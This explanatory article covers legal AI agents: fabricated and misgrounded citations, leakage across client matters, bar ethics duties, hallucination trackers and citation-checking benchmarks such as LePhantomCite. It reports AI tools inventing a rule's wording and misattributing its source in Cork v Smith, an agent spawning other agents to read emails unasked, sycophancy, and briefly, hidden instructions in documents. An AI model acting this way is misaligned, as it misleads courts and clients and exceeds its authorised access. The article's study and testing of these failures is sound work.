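# Fabricated citations, leakage between client sessions and tool misuse in legal AI agents, and how they are tested

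## What legal AI agents do and why law firms are cautious about them

A legal AI agent is software that carries out legal work in several steps with limited human input. It is built around a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The model plans the steps, and the agent can use tools to search case law, read client files, send email or change a record. Lawyers use these agents to do research, review documents, draft court papers and handle the intake of new clients.

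This reach also creates risks. An agent can cite cases that do not exist or do not support the argument. It can carry one client's information into another client's work. It can also misuse its tools, either by mistake or because an outsider hid an instruction in a document it read.

### One task, from request to draft

Marlow Pike, an imaginary law firm, has an agent with four tools: it can search case law, search the firm's own files, send email and edit the court calendar, where the firm keeps its filing deadlines. Two of the firm's matters involve the same parts supplier. A matter is one piece of legal work for one client, with its own file and number. In Matter A, the firm represents a manufacturer that is suing the supplier over late deliveries. In Matter B, it represents an investor negotiating to buy the supplier. The investor's file holds the supplier's confidential accounts, including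 the sum for which the supplier would settle with the manufacturer.

Each client knows about the other's engagement and has consented to it in writing, on condition that the firm maintains an ethical wall around Matter B. An ethical wall keeps confidential information from people in the same firm who are working on a conflicting matter. In practice, that means separate teams, locked folders and an instruction not to discuss the matter with the other team.

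The supplier now asks the court to dismiss the manufacturer's suit. An associate on Matter A wants a response brief drafted, the filing deadline added to the calendar, and the draft emailed to the partner.

A plain chatbot can help only with the drafting. The associate pastes in the supplier's motion, and the model produces a draft from that text and from patterns it learned in training. The associate still has to look up the cases, work out the deadline and send the email.

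The agent receives a whole task. The model first writes a plan: find the motion, establish the deadline, research the disputed points, draft, send. It then produces a tool call, which is a request to run an outside function such as a case-law search. Separate software runs the search and adds the results to the text the model reads next. The model then produces another call, and this repeats until the task is done. The model can act on the calendar or mail server only through this software, so a firm can add permission checks between a request and its execution.

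Much of this loop is retrieval, which means fetching documents or passages and giving them to the model as it answers. At Marlow Pike, the agent retrieves the supplier's motion from the firm's files and some passages from earlier judgments. It may also use memory, which is information an agent stores outside the model and can reuse in later sessions. A session is one continuous period of work between a user and an agent. For example, the agent may have stored a note in March that this partner likes short introductions. The agent then edits the calendar, completes the draft and emails it. The partner sees the draft but not the trajectory, which is the full record of the run, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls, results, memory and final answer.

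Suppose the agent calculated the deadline from an outdated version of the court's rules. A chatbot that made the same mistake would have shown the wrong date to a lawyer, who would still have had to enter it in the calendar. The agent has already entered it, and other people at the firm now rely on it. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that agentic systems can compound the risk from hallucinations, which are outputs that state something false or cite a source that does not support the claim.

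Chatbots and agents are hard to tell apart, since many chatbots now search the web and keep notes on their users. For a law firm, what the system can access and whether a person approves its actions beforehand matter more than the label. The California committee bases the lawyer's obligations on those two things, and asks for more diligence as the system's access and autonomy grow.

Delegation can also spread further than the person who started it expects. The Oregon State Bar's *Formal Opinion No 2026-208* (2026), on agents that handle client intake, describes systems that, once given a goal, create further agents with no human input. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports an example from a proposed Florida Bar opinion, which still awaited a vote in early December 2026. In it, a lawyer gives an agent broad access and asks it to manage a calendar.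 Without being asked, the agent could then assign other agents to review the lawyer's emails, record and transcribe meetings, notify the people due to attend and propose agendas. Each of these tasks involves confidential material.

### The duties that turn an error into a liability

Lawyers are personally responsible for mistakes like these. In the United States, each state sets its own rules of conduct, and most follow the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). Five groups of duties are relevant to agents.

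| Duty | ABA Model Rule | An event at Marlow Pike that would engage it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.1 | A lawyer relies, without checking, on a deadline that the agent took from outdated court rules |
| Confidentiality | 1.6 | The agent emails the manufacturer's draft brief to the supplier's lawyers |
| Conflicts of interest | 1.7 to 1.10 | The supplier's settlement figure, from Matter B, appears in advice on Matter A |
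| Candour to the court | 3.3 | The firm learns that its brief cites a non-existent case and does not correct it |
| Supervision | 5.3 | No one at the firm set limits on the agent's email tool or reviewed how lawyers used it |

The ABA's ethics committee applied most of these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. The committee told lawyers to check a tool's output to a degree that fits the tool and the task. It also warned of the problem in Matters A and B. A tool that learns from what lawyers type into it could reveal one client's information to colleagues on another matter, even if nobody outside the firm uses it.

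The California guidance, which replaced a 2023 version, addresses agents directly. It warns that a poorly configured system with standing access to email, client files and calendars could disclose information "across different matters". It forbids lawyers to let an agent send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review, or to let it file documents or communicate with a court on its own. Under the guidance, competence includes knowing how an agent retrieves material and how it commonly fails, and checking again whenever the supplier updates the system. Marlow Pike's agent can send email on its own, so that tool would need a human check before a California lawyer could safely use it for client correspondence.

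Under Rule 1.10, one lawyer's conflict generally counts as a conflict for the whole firm, so a wall alone often cannot cure it. Marlow Pike can act for both clients because they consented in writing, on the condition that the wall is in place. If the settlement figure leaks from one matter to the other, the firm has broken a confidence and lost its basis for acting for both clients. A court could then remove the firm from the manufacturer's case.

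Rule 3.3 prohibits a lawyer from *knowingly* making a false statement of law to a court, and from leaving an earlier one uncorrected. A lawyer who unknowingly files a fabricated citation (a reference to an authority that does not exist) might not breach the rule at the time of filing. Carelessness is still a failure of competence, and courts can penalise it under separate powers.

Bar bodies disagree about where an agent fits in the duty to supervise. Rule 5.3 covers nonlawyers who help a lawyer. In 2012 the ABA changed the last word of its title from "Assistants" to "Assistance", with comments that covered technology-enabled services. In *Who supervises the system?*, Meyers and Adler (2026) think this did not go far enough. Meyers chairs the American law firm Akerman and Adler directs its AI governance. They argue that the profession designed its rules for people and for tools with a fixed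 job. An agent has no licence to lose, yet it acts across a whole workflow. They say a lawyer must supervise "a system of delegated decisions".

According to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), a post on the Washington State Bar Association's blog, Oregon applies Rule 5.3 to the lawyer's supervision of the company that provides the service and does not treat the agent as an assistant. The California committee places the supervision of "technological agents" under competence. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, include a separate guideline on "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act".

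Marlow Pike could pick a careful vendor, sign a good contract and still connect the agent to the wrong folders. Supervising the vendor would not catch that mistake. The California approach suits leakage and tool failures better because it makes the lawyer responsible for understanding what the agent can access.

England has a close counterpart in the Solicitors Regulation Authority's code of conduct, which holds solicitors who supervise others accountable for the work done through them. Goodman, in a 2026 feature for the *Law Society Gazette*, describes *Cork v Smith*, in which a judge admonished the firm Pinsent Masons over AI-generated errors in material that a junior associate had submitted. The lawyers responsible for the case had not known that the associate used AI. The tool had repeatedly displayed reminders to check its citations.

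Clients can also damage their own legal position by using a chatbot before a firm's agent is involved. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine, which shelters a lawyer's case preparation, protected a defendant's exchanges with the publicly available chatbot Claude. The defendant had used it on his own initiative, and its privacy policy let the provider train on conversations and disclose them to third parties. Rakoff did not decide what would follow if a lawyer had directed the use, so the ruling settles little about an agent that a firm runs itself under a confidentiality agreement. The Florida drafters still propose that lawyers warn clients that their chat histories may not be privileged.

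### How firms limit their systems

Firms have responded by adopting AI quickly and restricting what it can access. Addleshaw Goddard, a British firm, has not connected its in-house model to the main commercial legal databases. Its head of research and development told Goodman that when lawyers ask the model a legal question, it refers them to the firm's research page. Bird & Bird keeps a person in the loop for every approved tool. Alex Smith of iManage, whose software manages documents for law firms, described many requests for tighter permissions, because firms hold some data they cannot expose to AI.

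These remarks come from a few large firms and a supplier, so they don't show how common each precaution is, but they do show that accuracy is only one of the concerns. Connecting a model to LexisNexis might reduce invented cases, but it wouldn't prevent access to the Matter B file.

### What reaches the public record

Of the three failures, only fabricated citations leave a substantial public record. A lawyer cites a case in a brief, the opposing side cannot find it, and a judge writes a decision about the incident. Damien Charlotin, a Paris-based researcher and lecturer, has collected such decisions since April 2025. His collection, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation alone is not enough, though he makes some exceptions where the use of AI remained unconfirmed.

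His total was 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Goodman gives 1,598 for 9 June, including 1,115 from the United States and 59 from the United Kingdom. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,334 by 23 November.

Still, the pace seems to be slowing. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the slowdown to better models and tools. The latest figures are less certain, because the total rose by 736 after 9 June, while the quarterly counts suggest a rise of only about 600. Charlotin has probably been adding older decisions as he finds them, so the recent quarters may grow too. Even so, the fourth quarter would need many late additions to match the first.

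People who count these cases draw different conclusions. Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". The English barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, still considers the problem significant and says he had expected technology to have largely solved it by now. Unlike Charlotin's, his collection includes suspected and disputed incidents. About 64% of his entries involve people or companies without a lawyer, 18% involve lawyers or law firms, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Neither collection can yield an error rate, because that would require knowing how many filings people prepared with AI in the same period, including those in which a lawyer caught the mistake in time.

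The counts also don't provide much evidence about agents, because the people whom courts caught were most often using chatbots, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Unlike a chatbot with no access to a legal database, Marlow Pike's agent searches real case law, though it can still misread what it finds.

An opposing lawyer can look up a fabricated citation, but nobody in a similar position checks for leaks or wrong tool calls. If the supplier's settlement figure appears in a draft for Matter A, the associate may not recognise where it came from. If someone does, the firm may have to tell the investor, but its duty of confidentiality gives it good reason to keep the details from everyone else. A wrong calendar entry attracts even less notice, since a secretary corrects it and the only trace is a line in the firm's logs. As Smith pointed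 out to Goodman, even a drafting mistake in a contract may go unnoticed until the parties fall out, whereas litigation tends to expose hallucinations because each side checks the other.

A small number of publicly reported leaks would be weak evidence that leaks are rare. Researchers can compare test results on false citations with thousands of court decisions, but they depend much more on experiments to study leakage and tool misuse. Many of those experiments come from general research on AI agents and involve no legal work.

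## How agents come to cite cases that do not exist or do not support the claim

Marlow Pike's agent needs authorities for its response brief, and each citation can be wrong in several ways. In *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), the name identifies the parties, and "997 F.2d 762" means that the decision begins on page 762 of volume 997 of a series of law reports. The number 767 is the pincite, the exact page that the lawyer relies on. The brackets give the court and the year. A lawyer who cites the decision also claims that it supports the sentence in which it is cited.

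In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) studied American court filings and sorted false citations into five types. Four of the examples in the table come from real filings, and the pincite example is an error the researchers created for a test.

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | There is no such case | A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" |
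| Mismatched case name | The name belongs to one case and the reference to another | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with the database number of *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
| Incorrect pincite | The case is right but the page is wrong | "830 F.3d at 511" in place of page 514 |
| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the decision | A plaintiff quoted *Chambers v. NASCO* on courts' power to punish bad faith, in words the decision does not contain |
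| Misrepresented content | The case does not support the claim | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for what a defamation plaintiff must prove about the words used, which the decision does not discuss |

One citation can contain several of these errors. A lawyer can find the first two types by looking up the reference in a legal database. To find the other three, someone has to open the decision, and to find misrepresented content they also have to understand it. A citation with misrepresented content is misgrounded, meaning the authority is real but does not support the claim.

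### Five routes to a bad citation

The simplest cause is that the model writes the citation from what it learned in training, without looking anything up. Landmark cases appear so often in training text that the numbers the model predicts are usually correct. An obscure case may appear once or never, but the model can still reproduce the format. It fills in a plausible volume, page and year, producing what looks just like a genuine citation.

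False citations can enter a brief even after proper research. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hallucinated Citations Created When Using Generative AI* (2025) reproduces a declaration by a lawyer who had found authorities on Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and put some of them into a brief. The lawyer then used Microsoft's Copilot to correct the grammar and improve the phrasing, and the false citations were introduced during that edit. An agent that edits its own draft could introduce false citations in the same way.

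Retrieval should help, because it gives the model the text of real cases. A typical system searches for passages that resemble the question in wording or meaning and passes the best matches to the model. If the search finds nothing useful, the model can still answer from its training unless the software prevents it. The search may also return the wrong case. For *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 Stanford University study, Magesh, Surani and colleagues asked the research product Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It attributed a real case to him. The researchers think the search matched the judge's first name to the surname of a plaintiff, William Luther.

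Similar wording is a poor guide to relevance in law, because a passage that closely matches the question may come from the wrong state or from a decision that a higher court has since overruled. Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion regulations as current law, although the US Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. It cited a real case that was still valid but described the older law. For Marlow Pike, a search on late deliveries could return a persuasive decision from a state whose law does not govern the manufacturer's contract.

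Third, the search can find the right case and the model can misread it. Checking that the case exists would not catch this error. Besides the court's ruling, a judgment contains the facts, each side's arguments, and often the lower court's decision that the judges are about to reverse. Westlaw's AI product cited *Doo v. Packwood* for the view that a ban on running a grocery store was potentially unenforceable, but that was the trial court's view, which the appeal court reversed. The same product credited a court with recognising players' property rights in the online game Second Life, when the judge was only describing an announcement by the defendant.

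The user can also introduce the error. Models tend to agree with the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. Justice Ginsburg joined the majority in *Obergefell*, the decision that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States. When the Stanford team asked why she had dissented, a product called Ask Practical Law AI answered that her dissent was about imported copyrighted goods. That was a trial question, and most of the products handled false premises well in the main test. An associate who asks Marlow Pike's agent for "the case that says late delivery always ends a contract" may therefore get a correction, but should not count on one.

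Finally, an agent can carry an early mistake into later steps. If its research step produces a summary that misstates a case, the drafting step may rely on that summary without reopening the judgment, and a final check that compares the draft only with the summary won't catch the mistake. If the agent also stores the summary in memory, the mistake can reappear in another brief months later. A chatbot user can cause the same problem by pasting one answer into the next request, but an agent does it without anyone seeing the intermediate text.

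### The Stanford test of legal research products

The Stanford study is now mainly of historical interest, but its definitions are still useful. In 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, were advertising AI research tools that they said avoided hallucinations. The researchers put 202 questions to three of these tools and to GPT-4, which had no legal database to search. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so they could not pick ones the products got wrong.

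Eighty questions covered general research, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on place or time, such as points on which federal appeals courts disagree. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on someone's solar panels.

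The team graded each answer by hand for *correctness* and *groundedness*. An answer was incorrect if any part of it was false. The team assessed groundedness, meaning whether an answer's sources support it, only for correct answers. For example, the true statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell*, ungrounded if it cites nothing, and misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning. The team counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, accurate if it was correct and grounded, and incomplete if the tool refused to answer or cited no source.

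| Product, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% |
| GPT-4 without a database | 49% | 8% | 43% |

Ask Practical Law AI appears to match Lexis+ AI in the last column mostly because it gave so few complete answers. Of its complete answers, about 46% were hallucinated, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI and 47% for GPT-4. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, which meant more chances for a false statement.

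LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues accept that this could be true in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents, but their definition of hallucination also covers links to real cases that are irrelevant. They consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because the irrelevant citations are harder to spot.

The researchers also compared the hallucinated answers with the documents that each product had retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw. Reasoning errors, including misread cases, contributed to 28% for Lexis+ AI and 61% for Westlaw. Sycophancy contributed to no more than 6% for any of the three products. The categories overlap, and the percentages are informed guesses because the researchers could not see exactly which passages each model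 had received. They still suggest that a better search engine would have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, where the model often had relevant material and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, so these percentages are not error rates for everyday legal work. LexisNexis also released a new version of its product soon after the test.

AI research tools did better in a later comparison. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 questions on US law to ChatGPT, three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers. Half of each score depended on accuracy. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the four AI products finished within four points of one another and beat the lawyers on accuracy. The trade-press article *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal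 research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent, so the comparison cannot show whether the products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have improved since 2024. The results are evidence that lawyers doing research by hand are not a faultless standard.

### How often models invent citations

The Stanford figures are shares of *answers* that contain any false statement or misused source. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues used a narrower measure, the share of *citations* that point to no real case or to a case with a different name, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

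The Princeton team took court filings that contained AI hallucinations and reconstructed prompts that could have produced them. One prompt describes a woman who cannot afford court fees and asks for an objection, with relevant cases, to a magistrate judge's recommendation against waiving the fees. The team gave 92 such prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The resulting documents contained more than 8,000 case citations, which the team checked against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions.

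The early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The best release of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%, but the rate rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. This rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

The paper mentions no search tool for this experiment, though it lists the databases and web searches available to the models in a separate experiment on *detecting* false citations. The generation rates therefore probably show what models produce from training alone. An agent with a case-law search should invent fewer cases.

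It is not clear why GPT-5.1 did worse. A shift in newer models toward obscure cases, which may be harder to get right, cannot alone explain the increase in errors, because GPT-4o cited the least-known cases and had the lowest error rate. Liu and colleagues found that the cases GPT-4o cited had a median as low as 105 later citations, compared with over 500 for GPT-3.5, which mostly cited landmark cases.

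Liu and colleagues conclude that better models alone will not solve the problem. They add that newer models put more citations into each document, so checking takes more work even if the error rate falls. Charlotin, by contrast, credits better models and tools for the recent slowdown in his count of court decisions. The experiment shows that newer models are not always safer, but it covers only one company's default models and stops at GPT-5.1. OpenAI has released newer models since, so the 6.57% rate does not describe the tools lawyers use in late 2026.

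The choice of prompts may have raised the rates, since each came from a filing in which AI had already made errors. The narrow definition lowers them by excluding wrong pincites, misquotations and misrepresented content, so a citation could pass this test and still mislead a judge.

### The risk in a brief with 20 citations

Even a low rate of invented citations matters when a document contains many citations. Suppose a brief has 20, each with a 6.57% chance of being invented. If the citations are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't affect the chance of an error in another, the chance that all 20 are genuine is 0.9343^20, or about 26%, which leaves a 74% chance that at least one is invented. At the GPT-4o rate of 1.23%, that chance is 22%.

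Errors in the same brief are probably not independent, however. All the citations come from one model working on one subject, and if the model is weak on that subject, it is likely to get several wrong. An invented case can also lead to others if the model builds an argument on it. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* mentions a California lawyer whose opening brief contained 23 quotations, 21 of them made up. Such briefs reach the news because they are extreme, but independent errors at a rate of a few percent would almost never produce one.

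If errors cluster, fewer briefs are affected, but each affected brief has more invented citations. At a fabrication rate of 6.57%, a brief with 20 citations contains 1.3 invented ones on average. If every affected brief had four, only about a third of briefs would be affected, well below the 74% expected if errors were independent. Clustering also makes spot checks more useful. A partner who checks five citations at random is much more likely to find an invented case in a brief with four than in a brief with one, and finding one is a good reason to check the rest.

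### Why lawyers did not catch the errors

An invented citation causes trouble only if the people who should check it don't catch it. Court cases from 2026 show several ways this happens.

In August, lawyers defending the insurer State Farm in Los Angeles admitted that eight filings contained seven citations to cases that did not exist, along with some wrong case names and false quotations. The lawyer who prepared the filings had used the AI tool Irys. CalMatters reports that she wrongly believed that Irys was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that Westlaw "performed an internal cite check". Her lead counsel did not know that she had used AI, and the homeowner's lawyers found the errors.

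She misunderstood what the software was connected to. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a similar mistake in the *Cassata* litigation, where a supervising lawyer thought his firm had recently acquired an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw. Lawyers at Marlow Pike could easily assume the same, since their agent does search real case law. But having a search tool does not mean that the agent used it for every citation, or that anything compared the finished brief with the results.

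*Cork v Smith*, the English case involving Pinsent Masons, had a different cause, because the AI tool's replies repeatedly included instructions to check. The firm gave the court 59 pages of exchanges between a junior associate and the tool, which it was piloting. The judgment, *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026), quotes from them at length. The exchanges concern an invented rule rather than an invented case, but they show several of the routes described above in a single piece of work.

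The court had asked what power it had to release a liquidator from liability. The tool suggested rule 12.39 of the insolvency rules, which is about inspecting court files. When the associate asked, "what about 12.37?", the tool replied that rule 12.37(5) gave the court power to order release. The associate asked for the exact words, and the tool composed them from its "general legal knowledge". The real rule 12.37(5) covers who may apply when an administrator is being replaced. The reply included advice to check the wording on the government's legislation website. The associate sent the invented text to a senior colleague without mentioning AI or the warning, and the text went into a letter to the court.

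Shortly before sending the letter, the associate asked about the wording again. The tool tried to look up the rule and failed. When the associate asked where the quotation came from, the tool wrongly attributed it to the associate's own earlier message. The tool had invented the quotation, which had since appeared in the associate's instructions and several drafts. The associate removed the quotation marks and sent the letter.

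When the judge could not find the rule, the associate went back to the tool for help with a reply. It now placed the invented words in rule 12.37(8), which was also wrong. It correctly reported that the words were not there only after the associate pasted in the whole of rule 12.37, and it advised withdrawing the claim. The associate instead asked it to explain why the firm had cited the rule. It did, and a second misleading letter went to the court. Mullen made no final findings about the associate, who had not given evidence. He left the matter to the solicitors' regulator, to which the firm had already referred itself.

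Goodman calls this "a failure of governance, not technology", because anyone who checked the original text would have found the error. That is true of the two letters, and the partner and the senior associate both accepted that they should have checked, but the technology also failed. It invented a rule, misstated where the words came from and helped to write a misleading explanation. The warnings changed only the quotation marks. The correct answer came only after someone supplied the real text, which suggests that a working connection to the legislation might have prevented the episode.

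Other cases concerned the lawyers who signed the filings. In February, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers for the company Lexos broke the federal rule on signing court papers by filing documents with fabricated and misrepresented authorities. In November, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers broke conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge fined two of them but not the third, a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. If Marlow Pike's agent emails its draft an hour before the deadline, the partner will also be responsible for errors they had little time to catch.

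## Testing whether bad citations are caught before filing

Someone has to check the brief's citations before the partner at Marlow Pike signs it. Some courts now require this. In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules so that filers must verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Software can do much of the checking, and researchers have started to measure how well it works.

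### The steps of a citation check

Liu and colleagues published the log of a GPT-5-based agent checking an appellate brief. The brief argued that an early appeal would not impose significant "institutional costs" and cited "Mohawk, 130 S. Ct. at 608-09".

A checker first extracts the citation, the case name, any quotation and the claim that the citation supports. It then looks up the citation in a database. In one example, the agent searched CourtListener for page 608 and found nothing, because lookups use a decision's first page. It tried page 599 and found *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, which matched the name in the brief.

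The next steps are to open the opinion, find the cited page and compare the quotation word for word. The agent found the quoted words, but CourtListener's copy had no page numbers. A web search at step 28 found documents with page references, but not enough to confirm the cited page. The agent left the page unconfirmed and did not flag it as an error, which was right because the citation was sound.

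Finally, someone has to judge whether the decision supports the claim, because matching the quotation is not enough. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the defendants complained in January 2026 that the other side's brief contained invented quotations and law. The lawyer who filed the brief admitted using AI to revise it and filed a corrected version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. A program that compares quotations would have found none to check in the new version.

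Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener, offers a free lookup covering more than 18 million citations (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A model's memory can't replace this lookup. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) tested 21 models without database access. On tasks that required recalling authorities, 20 of them gave wrong or barely relevant ones more than 94% of the time.

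A real, correctly quoted case may also no longer be good law. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision. Citators make mistakes. *Filevine Takes On Shepard’s and KeyCite* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes a 2018 study by the law librarian Paul Hellyer, who examined 357 instances in which at least one of three leading citators had recorded that a later court treated a case negatively. All three agreed in only 53.

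### How LePhantomCite works

Liu and colleagues built a test called LePhantomCite to measure how well AI systems find the five types of false citation. They collected federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and cut them into short excerpts. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs and put errors into half of the excerpts.

They created non-existent citations by inventing a series of law reports, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". For mismatched names, they swapped in the name or reference of another real case throughout the brief, so that no correct copy elsewhere would reveal the change. They moved pincites to an earlier page of the same opinion and replaced one or two words in quotations with synonyms. To misrepresent a case, they altered the legal claim attached to it.

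The team was less confident that this method would produce realistic misrepresentations, so it added 300 statements of what a case decided, which language models had written for an earlier study. The researchers checked each one by hand against Westlaw and found only 42 correct. The full set has 1,300 entries containing 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are bad. The team set aside 390 entries for testing.

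The researchers' agent could look up citations, search CourtListener and the web, and open and search opinions. It kept a record that marked each citation, quotation and claim as correct, hallucinated or pending. Each run had a limit of 30 steps. The researchers also tested Claude Code, a general agent product from Anthropic, using the model Opus 4.8. Claude Code had access to CourtListener and the web and a limit of 30 turns, but it could make several tool calls in one turn.

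### Precision, recall and the main results

*Recall* is the share of the real errors that the system flags. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are real errors. A system can reach perfect recall by flagging every citation, but its precision will then be poor. F1 combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For GPT-5 in the researchers' agent, this gives 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 ÷ (0.408 + 0.844), or 55.0%. An ordinary average would be 62.6%. F1 is lower because it penalises a system that does much worse on one measure than on the other.

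| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without tools | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 in the researchers' agent | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash in the researchers' agent | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |

Tools raised GPT-5's recall by 26 points. Claude Code had the best F1 score. For every 100 real errors, it would catch 63 and raise about 20 false alarms, while the GPT-5 agent would catch 84 and raise about 122. A partner with time to check the false alarms might still prefer the GPT-5 agent, since a false alarm takes a few minutes to rule out and a missed error could end up in front of a judge.

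The systems also differed in which errors they found.

| Type of error | Recall, GPT-5 agent | Recall, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched case name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Incorrect pincite | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The GPT-5 agent's perfect score on non-existent citations probably overstates its ability to catch them. A simple list of real law report series would be enough to expose the fake citations in this test, but models usually place invented cases in real series. The score on mismatched names is stronger evidence, because the agent had to discover that a real citation belonged to a different case. The pincite score is uncertain by about 16 points in either direction.

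The agent also found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made years earlier. One brief had cited *Plyler v. Doe* as "Plyer v. Doe", and another gave volume 216 of a series instead of 276. The team added these mistakes to its answer key.

### Why the agents went wrong

Many false alarms came from gaps in the database. CourtListener could not find about 10% of the citations in the original briefs, mostly because they used numbers assigned by Westlaw or Lexis. The test entries included 132 such citations, all of them sound. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5 and 10.9% for Claude Code.

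GPT-5 did better than Gemini because it more often looked elsewhere when CourtListener returned nothing. For *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, it searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the same case and number, and accepted the citation. This approach will become less safe as invented citations spread through court records, because one false filing could appear to confirm another. Claude Code tried to find the decision itself, which would confirm that the case exists but not that the Westlaw number is correct.

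Missed errors had other causes. GPT-5 used all 30 steps on 29.5% of test entries, and 36.7% of the misses the team examined occurred because the run ended before the agent had checked the citation. The agent often wasted steps, looking up the same citation more than once in 39.7% of runs and repeating an identical search inside an opinion in 26.4%. This mostly happened after a failed search, when the agent tried again instead of recording the citation as false.

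In 8.2% of runs, the agent found a passage and then searched for it again in slightly different words. If the second search failed, the agent sometimes began treating an already confirmed citation as doubtful. Another 30.6% of the misses were reliability failures, in which the agent stopped before checking everything, overlooked part of the text or returned its answer in the wrong format.

More steps would help with some of these errors, but a full brief would need far more steps than an excerpt. The excerpts had a median of two citations, and GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt. The longest brief the team collected had more than 1,000 citations. For Marlow Pike, it would make sense to have ordinary software list the citations, give them to the model one at a time and keep the run open until each has a result. The model then couldn't finish early, though it could still misjudge a case.

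### Newer models and the problem of the right page

OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since this test, so its scores do not show what the best current systems can do. Later studies test other models on parts of the check and help distinguish failures to find information from failures to judge it.

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary based on an earlier version of the test, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson attribute the poor results on pincites to missing page numbers, not to the models' ability. Their data partly support this, since 19.9% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

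But missing pages cannot be the whole explanation. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) gave models the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the claim. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models caught the error 93% to 100% of the time. When Verma changed only the page within the same case, they caught it 37% to 61% of the time in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. GPT-5 caught 55.5% of the wrong pages in opinions, close to its score on LePhantomCite, even though it was given the text of the cited page.

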